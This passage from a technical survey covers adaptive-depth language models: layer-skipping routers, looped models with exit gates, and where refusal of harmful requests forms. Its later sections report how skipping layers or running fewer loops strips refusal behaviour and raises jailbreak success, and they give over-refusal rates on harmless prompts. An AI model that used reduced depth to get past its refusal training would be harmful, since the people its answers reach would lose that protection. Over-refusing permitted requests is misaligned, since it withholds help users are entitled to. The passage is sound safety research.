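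FlexiDepth preserved the original model's average benchmark performance while skipping about 8 of 32 layers. A version trained without adapters kept only 28% of that performance. The result therefore shows that adapters, which are much smaller than the layers they replace, were good enough for many tokens, not that the skipped layers were useless. Benchmarks can also miss other damage. Li and Harris found that FlexiDepth gave harmful answers more often than the original model.

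Luo and colleagues recorded layer use on 100 news paragraphs and 100 lists of two-digit numbers. The minimum is 16 layers, because the lower half always runs.

| Task | Average layers per token |
|---|---|
| Repeating a list of numbers | 20.09 |
| Copying a paragraph | 21.95 |
| Adding up a list | 22.45 |
| Multiplying a list | 23.90 |
| Summarising a paragraph | 28.65 |
| Continuing a paragraph | 30.27 |

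Copying took fewer layers than calculating, as expected if harder work needs more depth. However, continuing a news story, which is unpredictable but involves no long calculation, took far more layers than multiplying up to ten numbers. Layer use here seems to follow uncertainty at least as much as the number of steps.

The averages also combine tokens that used very different numbers of layers. In sums, the numbers to the left of each equals sign, which the model mostly copies, took fewer layers than the result on the right. In the multiplication example, the difficult tokens, those in the results, consistently used all 32 layers, but the model still wrote that 945 × 43 is 40,515 instead of 40,635. Predictable continuations, such as "souma" after "Bis" in the footballer's name "Bissouma", took fewer layers.

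Averages over benchmarks are even more misleading. At one penalty setting, FlexiDepth skipped 10.42 layers per token on GSM8K but only 2.00 on HellaSwag, although school maths problems surely need more steps than choosing how an everyday scene ends. Written solutions contain many copied numbers and stock phrases, which may explain the difference.

*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) used a similar design to skip only the feed-forward parts of layers. The router's input is the change that attention has just made to the token's state, because this change tends to resemble the one the feed-forward part would make. The model kept 91.3% of its performance with 8 feed-forward parts skipped. In one solution, the model used many feed-forward parts for the number 36 when it first calculated it and fewer when it repeated the number as its final answer. The same token can therefore need different amounts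 of computation in different contexts, so a token's frequency can't fully explain how much it needs.

DiffSkip is weaker evidence that uncertain tokens need more layers, because its training reduces the penalty for tokens that are hard to predict, which builds in part of that pattern. FlexiDepth doesn't reduce the penalty this way, and neither does the system in *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which lets the user set the average share of layers to run. With that share set to 60%, one response from Llama 3.1 8B used from 2 to 31 layers per token. Tokens with a more uncertain next-token prediction used more layers on average, although the routers didn't receive that uncertainty as an input. The routers also tended to skip layers that had less effect on the rank of the token the model was about to write.

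Differences between tokens are better evidence of how much depth an input needs than the total number of layers skipped. When Zheng and colleagues removed the penalty for missing the target, the model ran at least 99.6% of its layers even when the user asked for 40%. With the penalty, it came close to 40%, but GSM8K accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 42.5% at the full setting. A router's layer count depends on a penalty set during training, so it isn't an absolute measure of how much depth an input needs.

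Which layers a model can skip also seems fairly stable. *LayerRoute* (Sikdar, 2026) trained routers on a 24-layer Qwen model ten times, and the same nine middle layers became skippable in every run, though whether those layers ran still varied between inputs. *What Layers When* (2025) found that early layers in its routed models used more computation on punctuation and the start-of-text token, while deeper layers concentrated on content words. Counting the layers each token uses can miss such differences, because two tokens can use the same number of layers at different depths.

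### When later layers make the answer worse

Running fewer layers sometimes gives better answers than running all of them. *Dr.LLM* (2025) reports higher accuracy with less computation, using routers trained on 4,000 examples of layer sequences found by search. FlexiDepth also beat the original Llama on several benchmarks. But these systems add trained components, which can raise scores even when no layers are skipped. With every layer switched on, Zheng and colleagues' adapted model still beat their fine-tuned reference model by 3.7 percentage points on an instruction-following test.

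*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi et al., 2023) tested models on classification tasks preceded by worked examples with either correct or incorrect labels. Up to a certain depth, intermediate predictions were about equally accurate in both cases. In later layers, the incorrect examples pulled the model towards wrong answers, and stopping before those layers improved accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues then switched off parts of the late layers. In GPT-J, where the effect was strongest, removing only the attention heads helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the feed-forward parts helped much less. This is consistent with late attention copying the pattern of labels in earlier examples. It also shows that the harm comes from layers the model uses, not only from a poor readout.

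The result has held up in newer models. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and their LayerSkip versions on eight classification tasks. When the examples were wrong, stopping once the top answer's probability passed a threshold beat the full model on most tasks, over a wide range of thresholds. Some thresholds also kept at least 95% of the benefit of correct examples. They cite earlier work that used early exit against such "overthinking" outside language models, including a 2019 study of image classifiers by Kaya and colleagues.

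The late layers may improve next-token prediction while making the answer less true, so whether this counts as a mistake depends on the measure of success. Following a pattern in the prompt helps a model predict how the text continues, and if the examples consistently give wrong labels, another wrong label is a plausible continuation.

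## Models trained to choose their own depth

Routers added to a finished model have to skip layers that were trained to run for every token. Researchers have also trained models from the start to run for a variable number of steps, so that the whole network can adapt to stopping early. These models learn to choose a depth for each token, but their choices depend heavily on how training rewards stopping.

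Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time in 2016 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. It lets the network repeat its computation on an element. The network outputs a halting probability each time and moves on to the next element once these probabilities add up to almost one. A penalty for each repetition discourages unnecessary ones. The Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, applied the idea to transformers. It repeats one shared block of layers and can stop at a different depth for each token. According to *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), this halting improved accuracy over a fixed depth on several structured tasks.

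David Raposo and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Depths in 2024 for transformers with ordinary, separate layers. At some layers, a router selects a fixed number of tokens to process, and the others skip the layer. The fixed number makes the amount of computation predictable, but whether a token is selected depends on the other tokens in the text. A passage full of hard tokens gets no more computation than an easy passage of the same length, so the routing can't show whether one input needs more depth than another.

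### Running the same layers again

Most recent models of this kind are looped models, like the Universal Transformer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro. Its smaller version has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers. It can run the whole stack of layers four times, and each run is one step. A token can therefore pass through 96 layers, although the model stores only 24.

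Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, repeats only its middle four layers. Two layers before them prepare the input, and two after them produce the prediction. If the middle layers run $r$ times, a token passes through $4r + 4$ layers, or 68 when $r = 16$.

Looping adds sequential computation but doesn't let a model store more facts. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, the models memorised about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. On nested arithmetic that the models had to answer immediately, a three-layer model that ran its layers four times solved 92.2% of the longest expressions, while one that ran them once solved 11.0%. A model with twelve separate layers, which takes as much computation as the looped one, solved 34.8%.

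### How an exit gate works

After each step, a small gate in Ouro reads the token's state and outputs a halting probability $\lambda_t$, the chance of stopping at step $t$ if the token has got that far. The share of exits at step $t$ is

$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - \lambda_j),$$

and the last step takes whatever is left. The table works this out for halting probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 in a model with at most four steps.

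| Step | Halting probability | Chance of reaching the step | Exit share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 4 | – | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The mean is $1 \times 0.10 + 2 \times 0.45 + 3 \times 0.36 + 4 \times 0.09 = 2.44$ steps. When Ouro generates text, it stops at the first step where the running total reaches a chosen threshold, rather than drawing an exit at random. A threshold of 0.9 stops this token at step 3, and 0.5 stops it at step 2, although the gate's output is the same in both cases.

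### What the training penalty rewards

During training, Ouro makes a prediction after every step. If $\ell_t$ is the prediction error (the loss) at step $t$, the training objective for one token is to minimise

$$\sum_t p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the exit shares, which is highest when they are all equal, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Without the entropy term, the gate tends to learn to always choose the last step. Later steps usually predict a little better, so training shifts the exit shares towards them. A step with a larger share also receives more training, so it improves further and its share grows again.

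The gate can also collapse in the other direction. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, found that early in training the gate sometimes learned to exit after the first step. Later steps stopped receiving a training signal, and the model continued training as an ordinary transformer. Without learning-rate warm-up, a gate with $\beta = 0.05$ had not recovered by the end of the run, while one with $\beta = 0.15$ recovered within about 1,000 training steps. The prediction error did not reveal the collapse while it was happening.

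The entropy term also influences a gate that hasn't collapsed. If the losses at each step are fixed, the exit shares that minimise the objective are

$$p_t \propto e^{-\ell_t/\beta}.$$

For an easy token that every step predicts equally well, the best share is 0.25 for each of four steps, and a threshold of 0.5 stops the token at step 2. The objective doesn't penalize extra steps, so training doesn't push the gate to release easy tokens after step 1. For a harder token whose loss is 0.1 higher at step 1 than at the other three, the best shares are about 0.04, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32 when $\beta = 0.05$, the value for most of Ouro's training. The same threshold stops this token at step 3. Marchenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in an eight-step model, where steps 5 to 8 hardly reduced the loss and the gate spread its exits evenly over steps 4 to 8.

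Zhu and colleagues also describe a second training stage that does take the cost of extra steps into account. They freeze the language model and train the gate to continue only if the latest step reduced the loss by enough. If $I$ is that reduction, or zero if the loss didn't fall, the target probability of continuing is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(I - 0.005)}}.$$

The paper describes a target near 0 as a recommendation to exit. But $I$ can't be negative, so the target never falls below about 0.44. If a gate always gave this minimum probability of continuing, it wouldn't reach a running total of 0.9 until step 3, even for a token that gained nothing after step 1.

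### Where Ouro's tokens exit

Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, recorded the step at which each token exited in four Ouro models, using thresholds of 0.3 to 0.5. Most tokens exited after step 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and practically none exited after step 1. In the versions fine-tuned to write out their reasoning, essentially all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated tokens exited at step 2 when the threshold was 0.3. Most tokens also exited at the same step as the token before them. They conclude that Ouro behaves roughly like a model with a fixed, lower depth.

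They blame the entropy term because it pushes each token separately towards a spread of exits. They instead apply the penalty to the exit shares averaged over a training batch, so a token can strongly favour one exit as long as the batch as a whole stays spread out.

Mishra and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch to compare the two penalties. With the original penalty, most tokens exited at step 3 or 4 and tended to shift between those steps together. With the new penalty, exits varied much more from one token to the next, and in the few samples they inspected, the tokens that exited early were easy ones such as commas and spaces. The average depth was about three steps with either penalty. Changing one term in the training objective can therefore greatly change how a model allocates its steps, even when the design, data and average depth stay the same.

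The kind of text seems to matter less. In *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) found that, at a given threshold, Ouro 1.4B and Huginn each had similar exit distributions for short instructions, chat conversations and summaries of scientific papers. Wei and colleagues found much the same for early exit in an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B.

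A gate's exit step therefore depends on its training penalty as well as the input, as does the layer count of an added router. Later training can change when the gate exits again. When Marchenko and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a larger looped model and let the training adjust the exit probabilities, the gate collapsed onto earlier steps.

### Choosing per token against a fixed depth

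Even an imperfect gate could be useful if it outperforms a fixed depth that uses the same number of steps on average. A fixed depth must be a whole number of steps, but a system without a gate can average 2.5 by running half the questions for two steps and half for three. A gate that detects real differences between inputs should do better than that.

On MMLU, Ouro 1.4B scored 60.4% with two steps and 66.7% with three, so randomly giving half the questions two steps and half three would score about 63.6%. At an average of 2.5 steps, the gate from ordinary pretraining reached about 64%, hardly better than the random split. After the second training stage, the gate reached 66%.

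Text generation is a harder test because a token that exits early leaves no keys and values for later tokens to use at the steps it skipped. Ordinary models have the same problem with skipped layers. According to Mishra and colleagues, Ouro's published code avoids this by running all four steps, so it saves no computation. Mishra and colleagues instead let later tokens use the last keys and values that the exited token produced. This did serious damage in CALM, whose layers differ, but Ouro runs the same layers at every step. They think the method works without retraining because most tokens exit at similar depths. In their own models, where exit depths varied more, the method did worse until they included it in training.

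The table gives the average accuracy of the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro on six sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. The last column interpolates between the scores for two and three fixed steps.

| Average steps | Exit chosen per token | Fixed-depth mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| 2.60 | 60.6% | 56.6% |
| 3.00 | 62.0% | 61.8% |

Choosing depth per token clearly helps between two and three steps and makes almost no difference at three. For the 1.4B model on multiple-choice tests, where it writes no answer, exits averaging 2.63 steps scored 66.2%, and the corresponding mixture would score about 66.0%. That average covers all the benchmarks, so the comparison is approximate. Schwethelm and colleagues found that choosing per token beat fixed depth on GSM8K for both Ouro and Huginn at every average depth they tested.

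These results are good evidence that mixing depths within a written answer can beat using the same depth for every token, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens. Giving a third step to random tokens might also correct some errors and leave better states for later tokens. A test of the gate's choices would have to shuffle the exit steps among tokens while keeping their average the same.

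A lower average depth doesn't guarantee a faster model. If a server processes many tokens together, the quick ones may have to wait for the slowest, so a batch can take longer than its average depth would imply, as *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) points out. Schwethelm and colleagues fill the places left by finished tokens with new ones between steps. At the thresholds they selected, this raised Ouro's output per second by 32 to 53%.

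### Which tokens run longer

In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at which tokens get extra steps. Their model runs its whole stack of layers repeatedly. After each run, it averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and adds a scaled version of this average to the token's input for the next run. Each run has its own halting gate, and a token that halts stays halted. A penalty pushes down the lowest tenth of the gate values, so Song and colleagues largely set the amount of halting in advance.

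Tokens' halting steps only partly tracked their difficulty. In a version with 410 million parameters, tokens that halted at step 2 had the lowest average loss, about 1.0, and those that halted at step 4 had the highest, about 2.5. But tokens that halted at step 1 had a higher loss than those that halted at step 2, and some of them may be unpredictable. Unpredictability could also explain the rise in loss from step 2 to step 4, so the rise isn't evidence that tokens that halted later required more steps of reasoning.

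Song and colleagues report that their learned policy beat two fixed schedules with equal computation. One schedule kept a constant share of tokens active at each step, and the other a geometrically shrinking share. Both schedules also used the gate's output to decide which tokens to halt, so the comparison shows that the learned policy chose a better number of tokens to halt at each step, but gives little evidence about whether it chose the right tokens.

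Another of their experiments is less favourable to adaptive depth. A 70-million-parameter model that could run up to five steps, with about 10% of the computation removed, had a loss of 2.729, while a model that always ran four steps had a loss of 2.728. If the 10% refers to steps per token, the adaptive model averaged about 4.5 steps to reach nearly the same loss as the four-step model.

### Stopping when the state settles

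A looped model can also stop without a gate, when the token's state barely changes, as in one of CALM's rules. Zhu and colleagues tested this on MMLU, and at averages of two to three steps its accuracy was within 1 to 2 percentage points of their best gate's. Schwethelm and colleagues used a similar rule for Huginn, which has no gate. At a given threshold, its tokens exited at four to seven different depths out of a possible 16.

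The rule works best if the state approaches a fixed point, a state that the block returns unchanged. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes two features of Huginn's design that encourage this: the state starts as random noise, and the model feeds the input in again at every step. Together they push the block towards a result that depends on the input rather than on the number of steps.

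Researchers disagree about whether Huginn's states settle. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as converged once every later observed step changes its state by less than 2%. By that standard, tokens converge at widely varying depths, which are largely unrelated to their position in the text. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) measured whether a small disturbance to the state shrinks from one step to the next. It neither shrank nor grew, so by this measure none of the 2,585 tokens they examined, from seven kinds of task, settled.

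Both findings can be true. Suppose a state's first move is 1% of its original length. If each move is half as long as the one before, the moves add up to no more than 2%. If the moves keep the same length and direction, the state will have moved by half its original length after 50 steps. Under a 2% threshold on step size, both states would count as settled after the first step. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that the answer can't change if the total remaining movement is smaller than the distance to the nearest state with a different answer, but a small latest step doesn't guarantee that the remaining movement is that small.

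Stopping once the answer no longer changes is also unreliable. On a test of carrying digits in addition, Huginn got 69% right after 8 steps but nothing right after 32 or more, because its answers to every input had settled on the same wrong token. The number of steps an answer took to settle also didn't track difficulty. This failure doesn't occur on every task. Schwethelm and colleagues found that Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K stays flat beyond 16 steps.

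### When more steps make the answer worse

Extra steps can also hurt models that have a gate. The 2.6B reasoning version of Ouro, which was trained with four steps, solved 70.3% of AIME 2024 problems with three steps, 64.7% with four and 39.0% with eight. The 1.4B base model lost only about 3 percentage points on MMLU between four and eight steps. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, running every GPQA-Diamond question for more than one iteration lowered accuracy at every depth tested.

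According to *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026), recurrent networks trained on small problems can solve larger ones by running longer, but they can break down after many steps. Feeding the input in again at each step reduces this long-standing problem.

Viakhirev and colleagues tested whether settling keeps a model from losing accuracy when it runs for extra steps. They trained many small networks on Sudoku, route-finding and addition, mostly with 16 steps, and then ran them for up to 128 steps. Of the 164 runs that learned their task, 17 settled, and none of those lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy from the extra steps. Among the runs whose states drifted or stayed on the borderline, roughly a quarter lost more than 10 points.

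Penalising the size of the last step during training also changed this behaviour. Adding the penalty to a plain recurrent design raised its accuracy on harder additions from 12% to 88% and stopped extra steps from doing damage. On Sudoku, removing the penalty from the best design made its states drift, and accuracy on harder puzzles fell from 34% to 3%. A model can still settle without reaching a correct answer. A version of the Sudoku model without links between cells in the same row, column or box settled fastest but solved no puzzles.

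The best Sudoku model also took longer on harder puzzles, with its answer settling after an average of 2.8 steps on the easiest and 19.6 on the hardest. Viakhirev and colleagues warn that this pattern proves little by itself, because the states of almost any such network keep moving for longer on harder inputs. The extra movement is useful only if the network ends on the right answer. Running the Sudoku model past the 16 steps used in training raised its accuracy on harder puzzles from 19% to 34%, so at least some of the later steps helped.

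A model's states can reflect an input's difficulty without a learned exit policy. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes models trained with the same fixed weighting of steps for every input. On expressions harder than any in training, their predictions stayed uncertain for more steps and their states converged more slowly. Both measures also tracked input length when the models had to determine whether a string of 1 to 40 bits contained an odd number of ones.

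## Which layers recognise and refuse harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then refuse it, and these two steps may happen at different depths. Either step could make harmful prompts use more of the network than harmless ones.

### Whether harmful prompts get more layers

No published study appears to have compared settling depth, or the number of layers run, on harmful and benign prompts matched for length and difficulty. Chen and colleagues' measure of settling depth is suitable for testing whether harmful prompts use more depth.

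The nearest comparison comes from looped models. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) gave three Ouro models 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and used each model's exit gate to determine when to stop. The average exit point for harmful and harmless prompts differed by at most 0.058 of a loop. In the model with that largest difference, harmful prompts used about 1.4 more layers out of a possible 96. Harmful prompts ran slightly longer in six of the nine combinations of model and threshold that allowed early exit, and slightly shorter in the other three.

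This is good evidence that Ouro's gate does not respond to harmfulness, but weak evidence about harmful prompts in general. The gate releases most tokens after step 2 or 3 regardless of the text, so it could miss a real difference in the computation those tokens need. The prompts were also matched only partly by topic and not at all by length or difficulty.

Azizi and colleagues also asked whether harmful prompts need a different number of loops to get the right response. They measured the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. They tested an idealised rule that was told which prompts were harmful and used one depth for those and another for the rest. In Ouro-1.4B, its refusal gap was between 0.06 lower and 0.11 higher than when every prompt used the same average depth. A rule given every outcome in advance, which chose a depth for each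 prompt, reached a gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops, compared with 0.712 at full depth. Part of that gain is luck, because the rule could pick the best of four attempts at each prompt. Prompts may well differ in how many loops they need, but harmfulness seems to be a poor predictor of that number.

Measuring settling depth on whole answers is also a problem because refusals are formulaic. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I". Averaging over whole answers would compare stock phrases with ordinary text, which alone could make harmful prompts look shallow. In ten of these refusals, the logit lens showed "sorry" becoming the top prediction only at layer 22 or 23. This is weak evidence about harmfulness, since words in helpful replies may emerge just as late.

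### Where harm becomes readable

Probes can usually detect harmfulness well by the middle layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between the state of a prompt's last token and a learned harm direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8 of 32, rose steadily through the middle layers and reached at least about 0.4. For benign prompts, it averaged near zero throughout. Three other model families showed the same pattern.

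Li and Harris measured how well a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in Llama 3 8B. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At layer 16 of 32, the score was 0.946. In Qwen3-1.7B, Azizi and colleagues' probe scored 0.878 after a quarter of the 28 layers, 0.975 after half and 0.967 at the end. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that harmful behaviour by AI agents could be detected most accurately at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and slightly less accurately at the last layer.

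In the Ouro models, a probe scored 0.960 to 0.982 after one loop and 0.982 to 0.989 at full depth. One loop of the smaller Ouro models already runs through all 24 layers, so this early recognition is consistent with the results from ordinary models.

A harm signal that rises on harmful prompts and stays flat on benign ones doesn't show that harmful prompts take more computation. A signal that marks French text would also rise on French and stay flat on English, even if French were no harder to process.

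A probe might also detect alarming words instead of harm. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this with harmful and harmless prompts that were worded similarly. A probe limited to surface features scored 0.54, close to guessing, while a probe on the internal states of Falcon-Mamba-7B still distinguished them. Falcon-Mamba isn't a transformer, but the result makes it less likely that harm probes in general detect only wording.

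### From recognition to refusal

Li and Harris tested 200 harmful prompts. Of these, 62 got a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had marked them as dangerous, so the failure came after recognition.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The two were most similar around layer 12 and differed most in layers 20 to 28, where a prompt can activate one without the other. Some successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) left the harmfulness signal intact while the refusal signal was weak. Others also weakened the harmfulness signal, but even then the model often represented its own answer as harmful while writing it.

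Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found the two directions nearly at right angles at every layer of Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model. Differences in method could explain the disagreement about the middle layers. Chua and colleagues calculated both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts, at two nearby positions, so the directions should be somewhat similar. Kompella and Mahajan instead calculated the refusal direction by comparing answers that refused with answers that complied.

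Kompella and Mahajan matched each harmful prompt with a benign one but didn't measure settling depth on the pairs. In Sarvam, the harm signal best separated refusals from compliance at layer 9, while the components that pushed towards a refusal were in layers 14 to 18. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal at layer 8, the model refused 93% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The figure was 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14, so the model apparently uses the signal mostly before layer 14.

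Strengthening the signal worked only when it was repeated for every token the model wrote. In a single pass, the boost to a refusal token shrank from 1.7 units of log-probability at layer 10 to 0.6 at layer 14, and had disappeared by the output. In this model, refusal seems to develop over many passes, which a depth measurement on one pass would miss.

Other work on reasoning models is consistent with this. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the deep layers favour openings such as "Okay" on harmful prompts, whether or not the model later refuses. If so, the first token's settling depth would reveal little about whether the model will refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that the choice between refusing and complying rarely changes after about the first 20% of the written reasoning.

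In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a tuned lens to study how models that answer directly handle questions about hazardous knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the probability of a refusal's opening token rose gradually from about layer 11, and it rose further for questions the models often refused than for those they never refused. When Llama chose among lettered answers instead, the probability of the correct letter jumped within layers 15 to 18.

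Refusals may therefore form more slowly than some other answers. But a tuned lens trained on hazardous questions could predict a refusal from signs of a dangerous topic before the model had settled on refusing. Both groups of questions were also hazardous, so the experiment did not compare harmful prompts with benign ones.

Safety training appears to create at least part of the link between the two steps. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B, readouts at around layers 16 to 24 turned into words with a positive or negative tone, which then became the first words of the reply. Models without safety training did not show this pattern.

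### Which weights carry the refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. The table shows the results for a 28-layer model on 100 harmful prompts.

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Refusals |
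|---|---|
| All feed-forward parts | 61 |
| All attention parts | 8 |
| First half of the network | 24 |
| Second half of the network | 44 |
| Feed-forward parts of layers 8–11 | 13 |
| Feed-forward parts of layers 20–23 | 11 |

Layers 8 to 11 did best among blocks of four layers, and they came first in all six searches for the best combination of blocks, across two pairs of models and three benchmarks. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

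The results of the six searches agree less than they appear to. In the second pair of models, copying layers 8 to 11 alone produced at most 2 refusals on 30 prompts. In two of the searches, several blocks produced equal numbers of refusals, so a tie-break decided which came first. The results for each half of the network also differ between the two pairs. In the second pair, the first half produced 30 refusals over 90 prompts and the second half only 2.

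The effects of the blocks aren't additive, either. In the 28-layer model, the best six blocks together produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced that to 61. These results fit a refusal mechanism spread over many layers better than one stored in a single block. They are also compatible with the late divergence that Chua and colleagues found, because the weights that start a process may be in different layers from those where its result is easiest to see.

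Late layers can be a good place to strengthen the link. Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to activate both directions together on harmful prompts, mainly in layers 25 to 28. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced attack success to 15.7%, so the coupling accounts for only part of the drop in attack success. But ordinary training raised the refusal rate on the harmless prompts to 23.9%.

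### The safety cost of skipping layers

Li and Harris tested refusals in FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, the layer-skipping versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They also built SafeDepth, a layer-skipping model whose router learns from the safety of complete answers.

| Model | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama | 8.33% | 0.32% | 4.4% |
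| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 1.60% | 12.0% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 2.24% | 12.0% |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 0.92% | 4.0% |

The large losses are on WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests, while harmful answers remained rare on the more direct requests in StrongREJECT. The WildJailbreak percentages match 8, 40, 30 and 29 answers out of 96, so the increase is large but the sample is small. DiffSkip's figure is hard to interpret because 91.67% of its answers there got stuck in repetitive loops, compared with 4.17% of FlexiDepth's.

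When Li and Harris ran all the layers that FlexiDepth would have skipped, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell to 7.6%, about the level of the full model. Restoring the layers only while the model processed the prompt gave a rate of 9.6%, while restoring them only while it wrote the answer gave 36.4%. Most of the safety loss therefore comes from skipping layers on the prompt. But restoring them only for the prompt made the model refuse 27.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so refusing appropriately seems to need the skipped layers in both phases.

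The researchers then restored one layer at a time. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 for the prompt reduced the harmful-answer rate from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, restoring layer 32 made no difference, and restoring some layers increased it. These rates are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, in which case the improvement from layer 23 would be a single answer. Even so, the difference between layers 18 and 32 shows that which layers run can matter more than how many run.

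A single layer rarely decides whether a model refuses a harmful request. In another set of tests, skipping one later layer turned 6 refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged.

SafeDepth gave fewer harmful answers than FlexiDepth on all five benchmarks and used 24.5% less computation per WildJailbreak response. Much of that reduction could come from its shorter answers, which averaged 252 tokens compared with 358. The full model averaged only 123 tokens, used less computation per response than SafeDepth and gave far fewer harmful answers. On school maths problems, which don't involve refusals, SafeDepth used 29.7% less computation than the full model and solved 66.6% of the problems, compared with the full model's 70.4%.

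The same router design gave harmful answers to 46.8% of WildJailbreak requests before its safety stage and 30.21% afterwards. The loss of safety therefore depends partly on which layers the router learns to keep. FlexiDepth's training has no separate reward for refusing.

### Refusals with fewer loops

Running a looped model for fewer loops reduces its depth without changing its weights. Azizi and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the version trained to write out its reasoning, for one to four loops. They excluded garbled answers from the safety figures because an automatic judge can misclassify them as harmful help.

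| Loops | Probe AUROC for harm | Maths problems solved | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered with real help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.967 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 0.987 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0.988 | 79.2% | 85.7% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.986 | 77.5% | 87.3% | 3.8% |

With two loops, the model kept 89% of its maths accuracy but gave harmful help 5.3 times as often. The one-loop results are less certain because only 98 of the 260 answers to harmful prompts were coherent enough to count.

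The direction associated with refusal forms later than the ability to recognise harmful requests. After one loop, its cosine similarity to the full-depth direction was between 0.41 and 0.84 in the three models. The model with the highest similarity also kept the most of its refusal behaviour, though with only three models this is suggestive at most. Interventions show that the direction affects refusal. Strengthening it at one loop in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking raised refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and of harmless prompts from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, refusals of both kinds of prompt rose by similar amounts, so the intervention didn't help them tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

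Models differ in whether they lose refusal or maths ability first when their depth is reduced. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy when run for one loop. Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its maths accuracy with two of its 28 layers removed. Only 35% of the damaged Qwen model's answers to harmful prompts were coherent, but a second ordinary model also lost maths ability before refusal with one layer removed.

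Training can move refusal to shallower depths. Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B the same safety training in two ways, correcting either the output of the last loop only or that of a randomly chosen loop for each example. Over three training runs, the average refusal gap after one loop was 0.07 with last-loop training and 0.43 with random-loop training. Both versions rarely gave harmful help after one loop, but the last-loop version refused about 90% of harmless prompts and the random-loop version about 55%.

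The comparison was repeated on Huginn, a model that can run for 32 loops. After safety training on the last loop only, Huginn gave harmful help on 19.4% of harmful prompts when it ran for four loops. After safety training at random depths, the rate was at most 4.0% at every depth tested. At one loop, however, the model achieved this by refusing harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate. The gap between the two refusal rates rose from 0.003 at one loop to 0.379 at four and 0.531 at sixteen, so Huginn needed several loops to refuse selectively even with this training.

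## Whether false answers settle later than true ones

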